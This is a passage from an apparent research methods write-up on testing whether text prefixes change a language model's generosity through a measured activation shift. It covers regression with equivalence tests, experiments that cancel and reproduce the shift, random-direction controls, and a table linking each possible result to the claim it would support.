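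The team should also include a low-compute predictor based on the model's output. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe for whether a model was vulnerable to misleading shortcuts in physics questions beat a word-based classifier by 0.11 in AUROC. It beat a simple measure of the model's uncertainty by 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so it may not have been better than that measure.

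If the text predictor does as well as the shift, researchers have little reason to measure activations to forecast behaviour. But that result wouldn't rule out the shift as the cause of the change in behaviour. The model computes its state from the text, so a good enough text predictor could in principle predict both the shift and its effects.

### The regression, and how to conclude that nothing happened

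Let yᵢⱼ be the log odds of giving with prefix i in story j, sᵢ the prefix's shift, and tᵢ the text-only forecast for that prefix. The team fits

yᵢⱼ = a + b·sᵢ + c·tᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + eᵢⱼ

The slope b, the effect of interest, is how much one unit of shift adds to the log odds when the text forecast stays the same. The term uᵢ covers any other effect specific to prefix i. Treating the uᵢ terms as random draws makes the uncertainty in b depend on the number of prefixes, as it should. The term vⱼ is the model's tendency to give in in story j. Ignoring differences between stories can create a false link, as with the pooled bets in *Representation Without Control*. Here every prefix is paired with every story, which removes most of that risk, but a missing answer or an excluded story can bring it back. Letting b vary between stories as well shows whether the link would carry over to new ones.

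The team first fits the equation without tᵢ to test whether the shift predicts giving at all, then adds tᵢ to test whether the shift improves on predictions from the text alone. The text predictor must make each forecast without access to that prefix's results. Otherwise it can memorise them, leaving no variation for the shift to explain.

A small, noisy study will often produce a slope close to zero even when there is a link, so such a slope isn't enough to show that there is none. In an equivalence test, the team chooses in advance the smallest slope that would matter, and accepts "no effect worth caring about" only if the data rule out any slope that large. Suppose a shift of 2 would matter only if it moved giving from 50% to at least 55%. Moving from 50% to 55% is a change of 0.2 in the log odds, so the smallest slope that would matter is 0.1. The 90% confidence interval for b then has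 to lie entirely between −0.1 and 0.1. (The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level.) The table shows four imaginary results.

| Estimate of b | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.07 | No effect worth caring about |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.11 to 0.15 | Undecided |
| 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 to 0.09 | Real, but too small to care about |
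| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.22 to 0.38 | Worth caring about |

The first two results would both be "not significant" in an ordinary analysis, but only one is evidence against the link. Ruling out smaller correlations also takes more data. If the true correlation is zero, a study needs about 93 prefixes for an 80% chance of ruling out correlations of 0.3 or more, and about 212 for the same chance of ruling out 0.2 or more. The team therefore collected 220 prefixes.

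### Cancelling the shift, then producing it

To test mediation, the team keeps the prefix in place and moves the state back along d to where the prompt alone would have put it:

h′ = h(p + x) − [h(p + x)·d − h(x)·d] d

If d is again (0.6, 0.8) and a prefix moves a prompt's representation from (2, 1) to (5, 1), the projection onto d rises from 2.0 to 3.8. The team subtracts 1.8d, which gives (3.92, −0.44) and returns the projection to 2.0 but leaves the prefix's other changes in place. The team does this at every token after the prefix and at each layer chosen in the pilot, because if they corrected only a single point, the shift could return from earlier tokens or reappear in later layers.

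This changes the model less than deleting the direction entirely, which also removes the kindness the model would have shown without a prefix. When Aamir and Bin Adil deleted their capitulation direction, the model's answers changed even before the user objected, so they had to restrict the comparison to questions the model had answered correctly both with and without the deletion.

Next, the team removes the prefix and produces the shift alone by adding 1.8d to the bare state. The addition has to be the same size as the shift the prefix caused, because one ten times as large would show only that the direction can affect behaviour. The two interventions have four possible outcomes.

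| Cancelling the shift removes the extra giving | Producing the shift alone raises giving | Likeliest meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The prefix works through the shift |
| Yes | No | The shift is necessary, but only works together with something else in the prefix |
| No | Yes | The shift can raise giving, but this prefix has another route |
| No | No | The shift is a by-product of the prefix |

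Most real results will fall in between, and log odds are the right scale for them because a ceiling distorts percentages. Suppose the prefix adds 0.8 to the log odds of the behaviour, but only 0.3 when the shift is cancelled, and the shift alone adds 0.4. Cancelling the shift then removes 0.5 of the 0.8, about 63%, while producing it alone recreates 0.4, or 50%. This difference suggests that the shift has slightly more influence when the rest of the prefix is present.

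Any of the four patterns can mislead if the model has other routes to the same behaviour. Cancelling may fail because the model has spare copies of the information. Gilg and colleagues report that several probes at right angles to one another could all track a model's preferences, so the others might still have the same effect after one direction is corrected. "No" in the first column therefore shows that this one direction isn't necessary, but the model's representation of kindness may still be.

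Cancelling may also succeed only because moving the state disrupts the model enough to wipe out any subtle effect. To check for this, the team makes equally long corrections along random directions. The model's activations should normally vary about as much along these directions as along d, because interfering with a direction that varies more does more damage. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) matched its controls in this way. It studied how Llama-3.3-70B sometimes corrects itself mid-answer after steering has taken it off course. Switching off 26 internal features linked to this behaviour cut its rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, whereas switching off 26 random features with similar activity raised it slightly, to 4.2%.

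If the team produces the shift without the prefix, self-correction could also hide its effect. A full task gives the model room to correct itself visibly, which a one-word answer does not, and later layers might offset the shift without leaving any trace in the text. A more ordinary explanation for failing to reproduce the effect is that the intervention supplies only part of what the prefix does. Cheng and Kriegeskorte point out that even copying the whole state from one prompt into another isn't equivalent to running the first prompt, because the surrounding tokens still belong to the second. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, putting a date before the question scored 0.61 to 0.81, better than steering in all four models, probably because the text supplied something that the single direction did not.

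A prefix may also affect behaviour in two ways that offset each other. If the shift adds 0.4 to the log odds of giving but the prefix's preachy tone subtracts 0.4, the prefix will appear to have no effect. Cancelling the shift would then lower giving below its level without a prefix. The team should therefore run the mediation test on a random sample of prefixes with clear shifts, including some that had no overall effect.

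Researchers can also estimate mediation statistically. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined why steering changed how often a model declined to answer. It attributed 71% of the effect, after adjusting for question difficulty, to changes in the model's confidence in the possible answers, and 26%, before that adjustment, to changes in how confident the model had to be before it answered. Forscher and colleagues used the same method on implicit measures. It can divide an effect between several routes, which cancelling one shift cannot, but it relies on a correlation between each step and the outcome. If kind prefixes also tend to contain instructions, and the instructions raise giving, the method will attribute their effect to the shift. For the kindness test, it is better used to supplement the two interventions than to replace them.

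### Which result supports which claim

Unless noted otherwise, the table applies to cases where the plain instruction to share raised giving. Each claim covers only the model, direction and kind of choice tested.

| Result | Claim it would support |
|---|---|
| Kind prefixes raise giving more than their opposite-value partners and the equal-displacement texts do, but b passes the equivalence test | Kind prefixes change behaviour, but the size of the shift doesn't help predict by how much |
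| b is positive on its own but near zero once the text forecast is in the equation | The shift tracks behaviour, but reading the prefix works as well |
| b is positive with the text forecast included, and new prefixes follow the predicted curve | Larger shifts go with larger changes, and the shift is useful for forecasting |
| Strings searched along random directions raise giving as much as the kindness strings do | The search or the disturbance explains the effect of the unreadable prefixes |
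| b is positive, cancelling the shift removes the extra giving, producing it raises giving, and random directions do neither | The prefixes change behaviour at least partly through the shift |
| b is positive, but neither cancelling nor producing the shift changes giving, although stronger steering along d does | The shift predicts behaviour without causing it at this size |
| Kind prefixes do no better than their controls, and b passes the equivalence test | Neither the prefixes nor their shifts have an effect worth caring about |
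| The interval for b is too wide, or the plain instruction has no effect | No conclusion either way |
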